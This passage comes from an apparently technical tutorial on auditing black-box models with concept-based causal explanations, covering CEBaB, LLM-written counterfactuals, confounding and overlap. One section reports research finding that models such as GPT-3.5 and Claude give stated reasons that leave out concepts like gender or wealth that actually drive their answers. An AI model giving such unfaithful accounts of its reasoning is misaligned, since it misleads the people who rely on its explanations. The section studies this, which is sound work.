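Deleting "ignored" leaves a broken sentence, which has the same drawback as an unrealistic image. Deleting everything after "charming" in the first sentence leaves a grammatical sentence, but "We left no tip" still suggests bad service. Turning the complaint into praise also means replacing "but" with "and", because the contrast no longer makes sense. Service may also be tied to other concepts, for instance if the soup was cold because the waiter was slow.

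Many concepts in a text also have three values instead of two, since a reviewer can praise the service, criticise it or not mention it. Suppose the auditor is examining a model that reads a review and gives a probability for each rating from one to five stars. The outputs below are invented:

| Version of the review | 1 star | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about service (original) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.25 |
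| Service not mentioned | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.14 |
| Praise for service | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 4.46 |

Changing a complaint to praise raises the predicted rating by 1.21 stars. Removing the complaint accounts for 0.89 of this and adding praise for only 0.32, so this model responds mainly to complaints. An auditor would need to try more than one kind of edit to find this out.

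### CEBaB: reviews that people edited

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to change one aspect of each (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned, while keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it an overall star rating.

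The edited pairs make it possible to estimate an *individual causal concept effect*, which is the causal concept effect for a single text. Write $u$ for everything else about the situation behind a review, such as the meal, the diner and the diner's way of writing. If $x_u$ is the original review, the effect of changing concept $C$ to the value $c'$ is

$$E[f(x) \mid do(C = c'),\, u] - f(x_u) .$$

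Nobody can observe the first term, so Abraham and colleagues replace it with the model's output on the edited review $\tilde x$ and estimate the effect as $f(\tilde x) - f(x_u)$. The average of this difference over many pairs estimates the ordinary causal concept effect. Because the model outputs five probabilities, each effect is a list of five numbers. For the invented review, changing complaint to praise has the effect (−0.04, −0.13, −0.33, 0, 0.50).

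To score an explanation method, they have it predict the effect for each pair and average the distance between the predicted and estimated effects. They use three distances. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the cosine distance compares only directions, and the norm difference compares only sizes. If a method predicted half of the effect above, its cosine distance would be 0 and the other two would be 0.31. If it predicted the exact opposite of the effect, its norm difference would be 0 and its cosine distance would be 2, the worst possible value.

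The table gives the errors for BERT, a small language model that they trained to predict star ratings. Lower is better.

| Method | Access to the model | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | None | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Another review with the target labels | Outputs | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Conditional contrast | Outputs | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner (a surrogate that uses concept labels) | Outputs | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
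| TCAV | Weights | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP (Shapley values for concepts) | Weights | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| INLP (erases a concept from hidden activations) | Weights | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM (retrains the model to ignore a concept) | Training procedure | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The simple baseline, in the second row, picks a real review by someone else that has the aspect labels the edited review should have, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for that review and the original. Abraham and colleagues emphasise that most methods could not beat it. This is encouraging for the auditor, because the baseline and the S-Learner need only outputs and concept labels, and together they have the lowest or nearly the lowest error on every measure. TCAV did poorly partly because the test measures the effect of a specific change, but TCAV is not given the direction in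 which the concept changed.

However, by the L2 measure, the baseline itself does no better than always predicting "no change". The L2 error and norm difference of such a prediction would both equal the average size of the real effects. TCAV's figures come close to this pattern, which suggests an average size of about 0.8.

### How good the human edits are

In 99% of the edits, most of the five labellers agreed that the aspect had the intended value. This check can miss other changes made by the edit. From one review, workers wrote "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" as the version with bad ambiance and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" as the version that doesn't mention ambiance. Three of five labellers agreed that the second doesn't mention it, so the edit counts as a success. But the star rating went from 1 to 5, and leaving out a remark about ambiance can explain hardly any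 of that change.

For 176 combinations of review and goal, the collection has two separate edits. The two edits' majority star ratings mostly differed by no more than one star, which Abraham and colleagues consider minor noise. That is true for averages over hundreds of pairs, but for a single review the wording of the edit could matter as much as the service, because changing service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by only 0.98 stars on average.

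The same change in service raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.42 stars on average, so BERT seems to react to service considerably more than human readers do. For food, the averages were close, at 1.90 stars for BERT and 1.84 for people. BERT also responded more to complaints about service than to praise, since removing a complaint raised its rating by 0.89 stars on average and removing praise lowered it by 0.45.

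### Rewriting with a language model

Human edits are slow and expensive. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to make them instead. The prompt specifies the concept to change, its new value, and the confounding concepts to hold fixed. For the invented review, the prompt would be to make the service positive and leave the food, ambiance and noise unchanged.

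As with age and grey hair, the user must decide which related concepts may change too. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who describes a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. A bad cough can cause a sore throat. To measure the direct effect of the cough on a diagnosis model, the rewriter should make the cough milder and leave the sore throat unchanged. To measure the total effect, it should let the throat improve too. When they asked GPT-4 for total-effect rewrites, one result left the sore throat largely unchanged and another made it milder. An average over such rewrites is correct only if the throat improves as often as it would in real patients, which the prompt does not ensure.

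### Matching with existing texts

Rewriting every text can be too slow or costly, and sending private texts to an outside model may not be allowed. As an alternative, Gat and colleagues search a pool of existing texts for one that could stand in for the rewrite. They turn each text into a vector $\phi(x)$ and choose

$$m(x) = \arg\max_{x'\,:\,C(x') = c'} s\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big) ,$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity. This is the existing text most similar to $x$ among those in which the concept already has the new value.

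An ordinary measure of similarity might choose a review with the same style but worse food. They therefore train $\phi$ on four kinds of text, in order of preference:

1. rewrites by ChatGPT that change the right concept
2. real reviews that agree with the original on the confounding concepts
3. rewrites that change a wrong concept
4. real reviews that disagree with the original on the confounding concepts

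For each of the six possible pairs of kinds, training minimises

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x, x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x, x_+)/\tau} + \sum_{x_-} e^{s(x, x_-)/\tau}} ,$$

where $s(x, x')$ is short for $s(\phi(x), \phi(x'))$, $x_+$ runs over texts of the preferred kind, $x_-$ runs over texts of the other kind, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The value falls as the preferred texts move closer to $x$ than the others. Once the training is over, matching needs no language model to write anything and runs up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting.

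Gat and colleagues tested both approaches on CEBaB with five models. They had trained DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on the reviews, but not the two sizes of Llama 2. The table gives the error averaged over the five models, 24 concept changes and the three distances, using either one substitute text per review or the average of ten.

| Substitute text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
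| Rewrite by ChatGPT, with three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the same predicted labels as the rewrite should have | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting is clearly better. For BERT, a single rewrite had an L2 error between 0.42 and 0.47, roughly half of what predicting no change would probably give. T5 did slightly better than ChatGPT, perhaps because it was trained on edits written for CEBaB and so had learned the style of the edits in the test.

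The case for learned matching is weaker. Ten random reviews gave an error of 0.54, nearly as low as the 0.52 from one carefully chosen match. With ten texts each, learned matching had an error only 0.03 lower than choosing at random among reviews with the right labels. The pool had only about 730 reviews, though. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to it, learned matching found them so reliably that its error fell to 0.09. An auditor with a very large pool might therefore get lower errors than those in the table, although few pools contain near-copies of a review that differ in one concept.

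### A theorem about approximate counterfactuals

Gat and colleagues also prove a result about how explanation methods rank concept changes. They call a method *order-faithful* if it gives one change a higher expected score than another exactly when the first has the higher causal concept effect. The scores themselves don't have to equal the effects.

Write $x_{c'}$ for the true counterfactual, the text that would have existed if only the concept had been different. A substitute $\tilde x$ is an *approximate counterfactual* if

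$$f(\tilde x) = f(x_{c'}) + \epsilon, \qquad E[\epsilon] = 0 .$$

When the errors have a mean of zero, they average out in expectation, so the expected score equals the causal concept effect and the ranking is right. In the second half of the theorem, Gat and colleagues consider methods that use only the observed texts, the model's outputs on them and the labels of the concept in question. They show that a hidden confounder can reverse the true order of two effects without changing any of these data. Such a method would give the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one. Their counterexample uses a model with direct access to the hidden concept, so it applies to a model that reads only text if the text reveals that concept.

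The first half offers limited reassurance because the condition $E[\epsilon] = 0$ rules out the main problem, which is systematic error in the rewrites. Suppose the true effect of better service is 0.30 and that of better ambiance is 0.35. If the rewriter also makes the whole review more cheerful whenever it improves the service, and this adds 0.10, service will appear to matter more than ambiance. Averaging ten rewrites reduces random errors but not this one, because all ten would be too cheerful. Whether the condition holds also depends on the model being explained, since a rewrite that is slightly too long is harmless only if the model ignores length. Even if the condition holds, a small sample can rank the concepts in the wrong order, because the theorem concerns expected scores.

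### LIBERTy: counterfactuals by construction

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid edits altogether by controlling how the texts come about. CEBaB's reviews are short, its four concepts have simple relationships, and its human edits only approximate the true counterfactuals. In *LIBERTy*, every text comes from a known process:

1. A causal graph specifies which concepts influence which, and random noise determines the rest of each concept's value.
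2. A language model writes a text that expresses these values. It also receives a template taken from a real text and a description of the author.
3. To make the counterfactual, the program changes one concept, recalculates the concepts that depend on it, and has the language model write the text again with the same noise, template and author.

The language model runs at temperature zero, which removes randomness from its choice of words. Given this process, the second text is the exact counterfactual of the first. The three datasets are for detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence.

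The counterfactuals are exact only relative to the process that generates the texts, which Toker and colleagues acknowledge by calling them "silver" instead of gold. If the language model writes a more confident CV when the candidate's race changes, that confidence counts as part of the effect of race. This is legitimate for studying how models respond to texts that this language model writes, but not for studying how they respond to race in CVs that people wrote.

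Toker and colleagues also define a measure of order-faithfulness. For two concept changes, they subtract one effect from the other, do the same with the explanation's scores, and count how often the two differences have the same sign across the model's output classes. A method can therefore do well even if its scores are on a different scale from the effects.

*LIBERTy* compares several kinds of explanation on five models. Matching with vectors from a model trained on the same dataset did best overall, although all methods left much room for improvement. On CEBaB, by contrast, rewriting was best by a wide margin. One possible reason is that CEBaB's reference texts are edits, which a rewriter can imitate closely, while *LIBERTy*'s are new texts that may differ from the original in many details.

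The benchmark also compares a model's sensitivity to a concept with the effect built into the data. Models trained on the data could reproduce this effect. GPT-4o and some other language models hardly responded to demographic concepts, which Toker and colleagues tentatively attribute to training meant to reduce bias.

### Comparing effects with the reasons a model states

A language model can also explain its own answers, and concept effects can be used to check those explanations. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example in which GPT-3.5 chooses between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the candidate who was now a woman in 70%. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills, but never gender.

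Their method needs only sampled answers, so it works for a black-box model. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question to change or remove each one. The effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution of answers from the old one, averaged over the rewrites. For the nursing question, the shares choosing candidates A and B changed from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30, so the effect of gender is

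$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42 .$$

This number is never negative, so it measures how much the answers changed but not in whose favour. GPT-4o also judges how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered. The *faithfulness* score is the correlation between these two quantities across concepts, where 1 means the model mentions concepts in proportion to their effects.

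Separate estimates for each question would be unreliable, with 50 answers per question and only a few concepts in each. Matton and colleagues therefore fit one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that concepts of the same type have effects of similar size. They used 30 questions from a test of social bias (BBQ) and 30 from medical licensing exams (MedQA). The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

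| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, scored highest on both tests, but the intervals overlap so much that its lead could be due to chance. The results for individual concepts are more useful. In one medical question about a young woman with signs of an eating disorder, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), yet Claude's explanations never mentioned it and almost always mentioned her vital signs, whose effect was 0.07.

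Explanations can score high even if they rarely mention a concept that strongly affects the model's answers. One social-bias question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which of them is incompetent. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question because its explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had the largest effect (0.37). But they mentioned the men's wealth only 2% of the time, although it also had a large effect (0.28).

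All three models nearly always answered "undetermined" to that question. When the rewriter removed the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues conclude that the explanations hide the influence of safety training, which makes models cautious when a question mentions social groups. This is plausible, but the original answer options refer to "the rich man" and "the low-income man", so removing wealth must have changed the options too. If the new options named the men by their tasks, they could have drawn attention to the request for help.

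If Matton and colleagues are right, GPT-4o's answers can depend on whether a text mentions a social group, even when swapping one group for another makes little difference. An auditor should therefore test adding or removing the mention, as well as swapping groups, before concluding that demographic information doesn't affect a model's answers.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, checked whether language models' explanations were consistent with the models' behaviour. They found that this depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation, and they advise against trusting such explanations in general.

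### How rewrites fail

A rewriter may change the concept only partly. If it makes the waiter in the invented review attentive but keeps "We left no tip", the predicted rating might rise to 4.10 instead of 4.46, and the auditor would measure an effect of 0.85 instead of 1.21. A concept detector can detect some of these cases, though one that looks for explicit remarks about service might miss the sentence about the tip.

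A rewriter can also change too much. In a second test, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite tweets about political topics to suggest a different writer. When asked to make a tweet about feminism sound like a teenage girl, GPT-4 began it with "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". When asked to make the same writer a farmer, it began the new version with "Gosh" and placed her "out in the fields". The difference between a model's outputs for these two versions reflects tone and setting as well as occupation, so any effect of "farmer" is partly an effect of GPT-4's stereotype of farmers. Removing a concept also usually makes the text shorter.

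Gat and colleagues filtered out bad rewrites by running concept classifiers on the texts used to train their matching method and discarding those in which a confounding concept had changed. When the pool contained faulty rewrites, the filter reduced the L2 error from 0.77 to 0.70. But it can only detect changes in concepts that have a classifier, and they had none for tone or length. They checked the rewrites themselves mainly through the comparison with human edits on CEBaB. Matton and colleagues report that GPT-4o's output was generally high-quality but contained some errors, and that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

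As with edited images, the auditor can compare two altered versions. She has the rewriter produce a second version that rephrases the review without changing any concept. If rephrasing alone raises the predicted rating by 0.20 stars, the effect in the example falls from 1.21 to 1.01. This control wouldn't reveal a side effect that occurs only when the rewriter adds praise, such as a more cheerful description of the soup. To catch one, she would have to read a sample of the pairs or have people label them, as Abraham and colleagues did.

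Biases are harder to detect when the rewriter shares them with the model being tested. In the study by Matton and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote the questions, judged the explanations and was one of the three models tested. Suppose GPT-4o associates compassion with women and tones down "compassionate" when it changes a female candidate into a male one. The measured effect of gender would then include the effect of toning down that word, and a reviewer model with the same association might not flag the change. The tweet test has a similar weakness, because ChatGPT's rewrites came closest to a reference written by GPT-4, another OpenAI model. Repeating the measurement with a rewriter from a different developer would help. If the two rewriters gave clearly different effects, at least one would be wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that both were right, since they may have learned the same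 stereotypes from similar training texts.

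## What the methods assume about the data distribution

A language model that has learned a stereotype from its training data can carry that correlation into every text it rewrites. Correlations in the auditor's own data can also mislead her, even if she leaves the inputs unaltered and labels them all correctly. Goyal and colleagues introduce this problem with street photographs in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together.

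### Cars and bicycles

Suppose a model outputs 0.9 when a photograph shows a bicycle and 0.1 when it doesn't, and ignores cars. The auditor has 1,000 street photographs. Half of them show bicycles, and cars appear in 90% of those and 10% of the rest:

| | Bicycle (output 0.9) | No bicycle (output 0.1) | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 450 | 50 | 0.82 |
| No car | 50 | 450 | 0.18 |

The conditional contrast for cars is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. But removing the car from any of these photographs would not change the output, so the causal concept effect is 0.

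If the auditor also has labels for bicycles, she can compare like with like. Among photographs with a bicycle, the mean output is 0.9 with or without a car, and among the others it is 0.1 with or without a car. Write $b$ for the presence or absence of a bicycle. The adjusted contrast averages the differences within the two groups,

$$\sum_b P(b)\,\big(E[f(x) \mid c=1, b] - E[f(x) \mid c=0, b]\big) ,$$

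and equals 0 here. A balanced dataset gives the same answer. If she takes 50 photographs from each cell of the table, the mean output is 0.5 both with and without cars. She could also keep all 1,000 photographs and weight each by $1/P(c \mid b)$, so that the 50 photographs of cars without bicycles count as much as the 450 with both.

TCAV can make the same mistake as the unadjusted contrast. In a version of the coloured bars where 90% of the horizontal ones and 10% of the vertical ones were red, TCAV gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0, although Goyal and colleagues' network did not use colour.

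### The choice of dataset

Every method needs a stated reference distribution, because the same model and concept can produce very different scores on data from different places. In a city where cyclists have their own paths, cars might appear in 10% of the photographs with bicycles and 90% of those without. The contrast for cars would then be −0.64.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the dataset matters in practice. They explained a single classifier, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two collections with human labels for objects and their parts: ADE20k, with about 20,000 images, and Pascal, with about 10,000. One of their methods would suit the auditor because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It is a surrogate that predicts those outputs from the labels, with a penalty that favours short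 lists of concepts. The concepts with the largest coefficients included:

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Methods that use the network's internals were no more stable. When Ramaswamy and colleagues matched 123 neurons to concepts, 60 got very different labels from the two collections, such as "pool table" from one and "horse" from the other. They also compared the TCAV directions from the two collections for 32 concepts. The average cosine similarity was below 0.1, so the directions were almost unrelated.

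They suspect that the lists differ because the collections have different contents. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The surrogate could also have contributed, because its type of penalty tends to keep one of several correlated concepts, and small changes in the data can alter which one. Fitting the surrogate to two random halves of the same collection would show how much the lists vary without any change in distribution.

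Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a collection similar to the model's training data, but an auditor often doesn't know what that data was. Even if she does, photographs from the place where the model is used are a better choice for learning how it behaves there.

Concept sets within one collection sometimes come from different sources. *CoProNN* (2024) found that in Broden, a popular collection of labelled concepts, the "striped" images showed animals such as tigers and fish, while the "dotted" and "chequered" images showed clothes and materials or came from drawing software. An auditor who compared the striped set with the dotted set would partly be comparing animals with fabric. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same concern about language models, where a neuron can seem to respond to different things depending on which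 texts researchers use to study it.

### Confounders without labels

The adjusted contrast was correct because the auditor had labelled the only confounder. In general, it requires *no unmeasured confounding*, meaning that she must account for everything that tends to accompany the concept and also affects the output. Selection needs this assumption whenever she interprets the score as an effect, and so do matching and surrogates. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the confounders in natural images, so they used generated images.

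Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, offer a way to calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain away a result. They study how a property of a text affects its readers, but their formula also works when the outcome is a model's output. Let $\tau$ be the estimated effect and $\sigma$ the root-mean-square error in predicting the output from the concept and the labelled confounders. Let $\nu$ be the root-mean-square size of the weights that balance the two groups. The bias from omitted variables is then limited by

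$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma \nu\, C_Y C_D ,$$

where $C_Y$ describes how much the omitted variables would improve the prediction of the output, and $C_D$ how much they would change the weights. Their *robustness value*, $|\tau|/(\sigma\nu)$, is the size that $C_Y C_D$ must reach before the bias could account for the whole effect.

Suppose the auditor has labels for cars but not bicycles. Her best prediction is 0.82 for photographs with cars and 0.18 for the rest, so $\sigma = 0.24$. Half of the photographs show cars, so every weight has size 2 and $\nu = 2$. The robustness value is 0.64/0.48 = 1.33. Bicycles reach exactly this value, because they explain all the remaining variation in the output ($C_Y = 1$) and their $C_D$ is 1.33. She couldn't know this without labels for bicycles, but she could calculate $C_Y C_D$ for things she has labelled, such as traffic lights, and consider whether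 something unlabelled might be stronger.

She should also look at how the outputs vary among photographs with the same labels. The model outputs 0.9 for 450 of the 500 photographs with cars and 0.1 for the other 50, so something other than cars must affect the output. If she sorts these photographs into two piles by output, she will probably notice the bicycles.

### Correcting for missing concepts

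Omitting a concept biases a surrogate in the same way. The street model's output is exactly 0.1 + 0.8 × bicycle + 0 × car. A linear surrogate that includes only cars gives them a coefficient of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is the effect of a bicycle multiplied by the difference in how often bicycles appear with and without cars.

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, try to recover missing concepts from the inputs themselves. They turn each input into a vector, subtract the part that the observed concepts can predict, and add the remainder to the surrogate as *pseudo-concepts*. If the rows of $C$ hold the observed labels and the rows of $H$ hold the vectors, the pseudo-concepts are

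$$\big(I - C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top\big)H .$$

The method assumes that the model's output is a linear function of all the concepts, observed and missing, and that $H$ contains the information about them.

Even when both conditions hold, the coefficients of the observed concepts can be wrong. The pseudo-concepts are uncorrelated with the observed concepts by construction, so adding them to a least-squares fit can't change the observed concepts' coefficients. Even if $H$ recorded every bicycle perfectly, the coefficient for cars would still be 0.64. The coefficients are correct only if the missing concepts are uncorrelated with the observed ones, and a surrogate without pseudo-concepts would then have the correct coefficients too.

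Estimates for individual inputs can improve, however. To estimate the effect of removing a car, the method predicts the output with the car label switched off and subtracts the model's actual output. For example, suppose the model outputs 0.9 for a photograph with both a car and a bicycle. A surrogate that uses only cars predicts 0.18 without the car, an effect of −0.72. If $H$ records bicycles and the pseudo-concept keeps its original value, the prediction is 0.26 and the effect is −0.64. If the user recalculates the pseudo-concept after switching the label, as Gao and Chen's formula seems to require, the prediction is 0.90 and the effect is 0, which is correct. But a vector computed from a whole photograph would also record the car, so the user couldn't tell from the data how much of any effect comes from the car label and how much from the vector.

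Gao and Chen tested *MCCE* on the CEBaB restaurant reviews by hiding one or two of the four aspects from each explanation method. With two aspects hidden, *MCCE*'s average L2 error for BERT was 1.02, compared with 1.29 for the S-Learner, a similar surrogate without pseudo-concepts. A method that trains on human-edited pairs of reviews did about as well, at 1.01, but *MCCE* needs no such pairs. These are errors for individual reviews, so they don't show that the coefficients are unbiased. The vectors also came from the hidden layers of the models they were explaining. An auditor would have to use another encoder, whose vectors may contain different information.

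A missing concept can also distort the scores of concepts that are on the list. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, made a dataset with three independent concepts, where the correct answer depended on whether at least two were present. They gave a concept bottleneck model labels for only two. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.999, although a network given the true labels for those two concepts reached only 0.875. The model's graded scores for the two listed concepts also carried information about the third. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't reliably prevent this.

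A longer list of concepts is less likely to omit something important, but is harder to use. In an experiment with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when the list had 8 concepts, and 57% when it had 32. They also question whether classifiers use all the concepts in such lists. "Toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were harder for a simple classifier to learn than "bathroom", the class they were supposed to explain. Some of that difficulty may be due to a shortage of examples.

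### When cars and bicycles always occur together

Labels for every confounder would still not be enough if 500 photographs showed both a car and a bicycle and the other 500 showed neither. The contrast for cars would be 0.8, and a model that responded only to cars would give exactly the same output for every photograph. The adjusted contrast would require the mean output for bicycles without cars, but there are no such photographs to average or to weight. This is a failure of *overlap*, the condition that

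$$0 < P(c = 1 \mid b) < 1$$

for every value of $b$. The auditor would have to find photographs that show one without the other, or make some.

Rare combinations cause a milder version of the problem. If cars appear in 99% of the photographs with bicycles and 1% of the rest, only five photographs show a car without a bicycle. Each of these five gets a weight of 100, while the other 495 photographs of cars get about 1. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is then about 20, so the 500 photographs of cars give roughly the precision of 20 equally weighted ones. This is easy to detect by counting the photographs in each combination.

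Controlling for more confounders tends to make overlap worse. If the auditor compared only photographs that matched in every respect except the car, she would have nothing to compare. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) makes the same point about texts, where overlap fails if the researcher treats the whole text as the confounder. In Lin and colleagues' terms, a detailed description of the rest of the text predicts the outcome well but may also reveal almost perfectly whether the property of interest is present.

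Some of these failures are avoidable. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) distinguishes a true lack of overlap, which makes the effect impossible to determine, from one caused by controlling for irrelevant words. For example, if the auditor matched photographs by street name, she might find that the photographs of each street either all had cars or all lacked them. Dropping the street names would restore overlap, and would do no harm if they didn't affect the model's output.

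She could also estimate the average effect only over photographs that show a car. This requires similar photographs without a car to exist, but she doesn't need to find a car in every kind of street. Removing a concept from real images estimates the same average.

### Concepts that change together

The causal concept effect isn't defined for concepts that exclude each other, such as "day" and "night". The auditor should treat these as values of one concept and state which value replaces which.

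When one concept causes another, as age causes grey hair, the user also has to choose between the direct and the total effect. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (by Anna Rodum Bjøru and colleagues) points out that the direct effect depends on the list of concepts. If "young" is the only concept on the list, its direct effect includes every sign of age. If the list also includes every visible sign of age and the user holds those signs fixed, switching off "young" changes nothing in the picture, so its direct effect is zero. The total effect is the same in both cases.

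Their framework calculates total effects from three components:

1. the black-box model $f$
2. a mapping $\alpha$ that turns the concepts $z$ and all other details $w$ into an input, $x = \alpha(z, w)$
3. a causal model of how the concepts affect one another

In practice, the mapping is an image generator. The causal model consists of a graph, a function that determines each concept from its causes, and a probability distribution over unobserved causes.

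Suppose the user wants to know whether a classifier would label a young woman as old if she were old. The user reads $z$ and $w$ from her photograph and switches off "young". The causal model then gives the probabilities that she would have only grey hair, only glasses, both or neither. The generator makes an image for each case, and the user runs the classifier on all four. The total probability of the cases labelled "old" is Pearl's *probability of sufficiency* for this photograph. For a group, the user averages this probability over the members.

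### Why an incomplete causal model gives an interval

Suppose that 5% of young people and 30% of old people have grey hair, and that the two groups are otherwise comparable. We can't determine from these percentages whether a young person without grey hair would have it if they were old, because the percentages don't come from observing the same people at both ages.

Let $a$ be the share of people who would have grey hair at either age, $o$ the share who would have it only when old, and $s$ the share who would have it only when young. The percentages require

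$$a + s = 0.05, \qquad a + o = 0.30 ,$$

so $a$ can be anything from 0 to 0.05, and $o$ anything from 0.25 to 0.30. Of the 95% who don't have grey hair when young, between 26% and 32% would have it when old. If the classifier labels a face "old" exactly when the hair is grey, the probability of sufficiency for ageing is somewhere in this interval. Knowing that nobody's hair loses its grey with age would make $s = 0$ and narrow the interval to a single value, 26%.

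The interval can be useless for rarer cases. The probability that a young person who already has grey hair would still have it when old is $a/0.05$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Bjøru and colleagues warn that two causal models can fit the same data and still give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty.

### The demonstration on CelebA

Bjøru and colleagues tried the framework on two classifiers of celebrity portraits, one for whether a person looks young and one for whether they look attractive. They used StarGAN as the generator. They learned the causal graphs mainly from data and used a language model to determine which of two related concepts was the cause.

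For one woman's portrait, changing only her age left the prediction at "young", but adding grey hair, glasses or both made it "old". The probability of sufficiency for age was 0.121 with a complete causal model and between 0.121 and 0.138 without one. Ignoring the links between concepts gave a probability of 0.

The table gives results for groups of portraits. The results for "old" come from faces that the classifier had labelled "young", and the result for make-up comes from portraits of young women without make-up whom the other classifier had labelled unattractive.

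| Change | New prediction | Complete causal model | Interval | Links ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young to old | Old | 0.972 | 0.970–0.973 | 0.966 |
| Add make-up | Attractive | 0.410 | 0.401–0.442 | 0.353 |

Make-up had a larger effect when the causal model also allowed it to change the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows. Adding grey hair was enough to change "young" to "old" for 58% of men but only 18% of women. Adding glasses was enough for 0.2% of people overall.

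The narrow intervals cover only uncertainty about how the concepts affect one another within a given graph, not errors in the graph or the generator. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that the poorer quality of the images with grey hair may have influenced the results. They also point out that StarGAN represents only two ages, so it may make a middle-aged person look slightly older or younger while changing something else. That could explain the odd result that adding stubble to young women whom the classifier had labelled unattractive changed the label to "attractive" for 14% of them.

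### Generators that repeat the correlation

An auditor who generates or edits images doesn't need a label for every confounder, but her tools must not reproduce the correlation she wants to break. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* gives an example of this failure in ACE, an earlier method for making counterfactual images. When ACE changed faces from young to old, it put dark patches on some women's chins, because beards and age are correlated in pictures of men.

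Bjøru and colleagues warn that the risk is greater when the generator and the classifier learn from the same data. If two concepts are correlated in that data and only one is on the list, the generator may change both while only the listed one appears in the explanation.

Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, identify a cause that doesn't depend on a bias in the data. Diffusion models usually have a guidance weight $\omega$ that makes them follow a request more closely. If $r$ stands for everything the user requests, guidance favours images in proportion to

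$$p(x)\, p(r \mid x)^{\omega} .$$

To remove the car from a street scene but keep the bicycle, an auditor might request "no car" and "bicycle". A high guidance weight strengthens both, so the bicycle may become more prominent when the car disappears. A model that ignored cars but gave clearer bicycles higher scores would then seem to respond to the car's removal. Xia and colleagues reduce this problem by giving separate weights to the attributes that should change and those that should not, which requires a generator with a separate input for each group. With an ordinary text-to-image model, the auditor can at least repeat the test at several guidance weights and see whether the estimated effect changes.

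### Should the inputs be realistic?

Realistic inputs keep an explanation relevant to the model's actual use. If cars and bicycles always appear together on the streets where a model operates, its outputs there will be the same whichever of the two it relies on. Unrealistic inputs can also produce arbitrary responses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that neural networks behave very unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. An edit that moves an input outside the data distribution may therefore create an adversarial example, which fools the model but gives the user no information about the concept.

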